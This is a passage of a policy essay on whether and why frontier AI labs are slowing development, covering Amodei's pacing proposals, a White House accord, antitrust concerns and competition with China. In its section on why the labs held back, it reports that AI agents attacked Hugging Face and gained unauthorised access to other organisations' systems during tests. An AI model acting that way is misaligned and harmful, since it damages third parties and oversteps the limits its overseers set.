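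None of these endorsements committed a lab to a particular speed. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs are letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Rivals may find it hard to trust a report from an evaluator that can't see everything or that depends on the lab for income.

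On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the Accord has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast labs develop. In his model, the Accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. Audits could reduce the danger by making labs put more effort into safety. But if every lab had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, instead of the 5 percent in Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent as long as they kept racing.

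In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also announced the pretraining delay, Amodei called for Congress to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, so Amodei would accept a wait at least four times as long if his rivals had to wait too. This fits a lab that wants to slow down but fears being the only one, though a lab that wanted to burden its competitors could ask for the same law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei also presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

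Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours later. They want to limit how far AI can exceed human abilities and to require companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each threshold. They argue that common standards would keep careful companies from losing ground to others. But they did not say how anyone would enforce the limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

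Their preferred way to set the thresholds, which relies partly on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), also has problems. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

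### Objections to slowing down together

Smaller companies fear that a slowdown would protect the leaders. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he argues that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, raises a similar objection to a slowdown arranged among the leading labs.

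Whether they are right depends on who has to slow down. Suppose the institute normally improves its models as fast as the leaders do. If everyone halves their speed, the institute will need twelve months instead of six to reach today's frontier, and the leaders will have better models to sell throughout. If only the leaders halve their speed, the institute will catch up with them in a year. Amodei wants his proposed law to apply only to frontier companies, which is closer to the second case. But the institute would presumably have to follow the same rules once it reached the frontier, and The American Conservative argues that new companies would find such rules much harder to afford than Anthropic would.

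A joint slowdown may also be illegal. In September, four people who use AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, also known as xAI), alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development. The plaintiffs say this will delay improvements to paid subscriptions. The endorsements of Amodei's essay aren't proof of such a deal, and the labs kept releasing models afterwards.

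The legal risk remains even if that lawsuit fails. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a pacing agreement as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, may forbid. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. A lab that decides alone to pause faces less legal risk than one that agrees with rivals to do so, so antitrust law discourages the mutual assurances that would make longer pauses easier. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support because of antitrust law.

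President Trump and other opponents fear that an American slowdown would let Chinese companies get ahead. Amodei estimates that American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up at most about a quarter of the lead. But the extra year or two he hopes for is longer than the lead. American labs could take that long without falling behind only if Chinese labs also slowed down, either by agreement or because they couldn't get enough chips or copy American models as easily. Amodei supports tighter controls on chips and copying.

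The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that this asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to catch up. The follower stops doing so when it becomes more worried about catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. A lab behind the leaders might likewise see their pause as its best chance to overtake them.

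The New Indian Express also doubts that anyone could verify a limit on self-improving AI. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were harder to detect. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. So the evaluators' access matters for any agreement between labs, even though their presence doesn't slow anyone down.

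### Why the labs held back

Both labs may have slowed down because the same kind of incident alarmed them. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Both labs then stopped some of their riskier work. The incidents would explain this even if neither lab cared what the other was doing. Each also had a selfish reason to be careful, since its customers and the government would blame it if its own agents attacked again.

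Shared alarm explains Anthropic's November delay less well. Amodei says no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted it. He could still have been reacting to the summer's events, but other labs had released several strong models since then, and Anthropic delayed its next model anyway.

OpenAI has said that it paused without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. Labs can evidently hold back for weeks without assurances from the others. But two weeks without some reinforcement learning, or six weeks before a new pretraining run, is short next to the year or two that Amodei wants. Labs may still need assurances before holding back for much longer, as they would in a coordination problem.

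Siegler lists several less flattering explanations that cynics gave in August: the leading labs wanted to keep out competitors, wanted to cut their spending before going public, or had run out of computing power. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning. A leading lab gains from any arrangement that preserves the current ranking, even if the lab is sincerely worried about safety.

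But if Anthropic only wanted to protect its position, it would have had little reason to delay its own model before anyone made its rivals do the same. The delay is therefore better evidence of sincerity than the September essay. Anthropic did, however, choose a fairly comfortable moment. It had released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it announced the delay eleven days after its stock-market debut, when it was worth around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

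Amodei now admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field," though he thinks leading helps Anthropic persuade other companies to adopt better safety practices. He has a strong incentive to play down the first effect, so his admission is some evidence for it, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. Zvi accepts both effects but thinks the safety benefit doesn't justify the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices inadequate.

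If Amodei is right about the first effect, his company's delay should take some pressure off OpenAI and Google. The delay is a better test of this than the summer pauses, because the two companies learned of it while it was still under way and no new incident had alarmed them at the same time. They may already have finished the models they release in December and January, so better evidence would be how they divide their chips between research and other work in those months.
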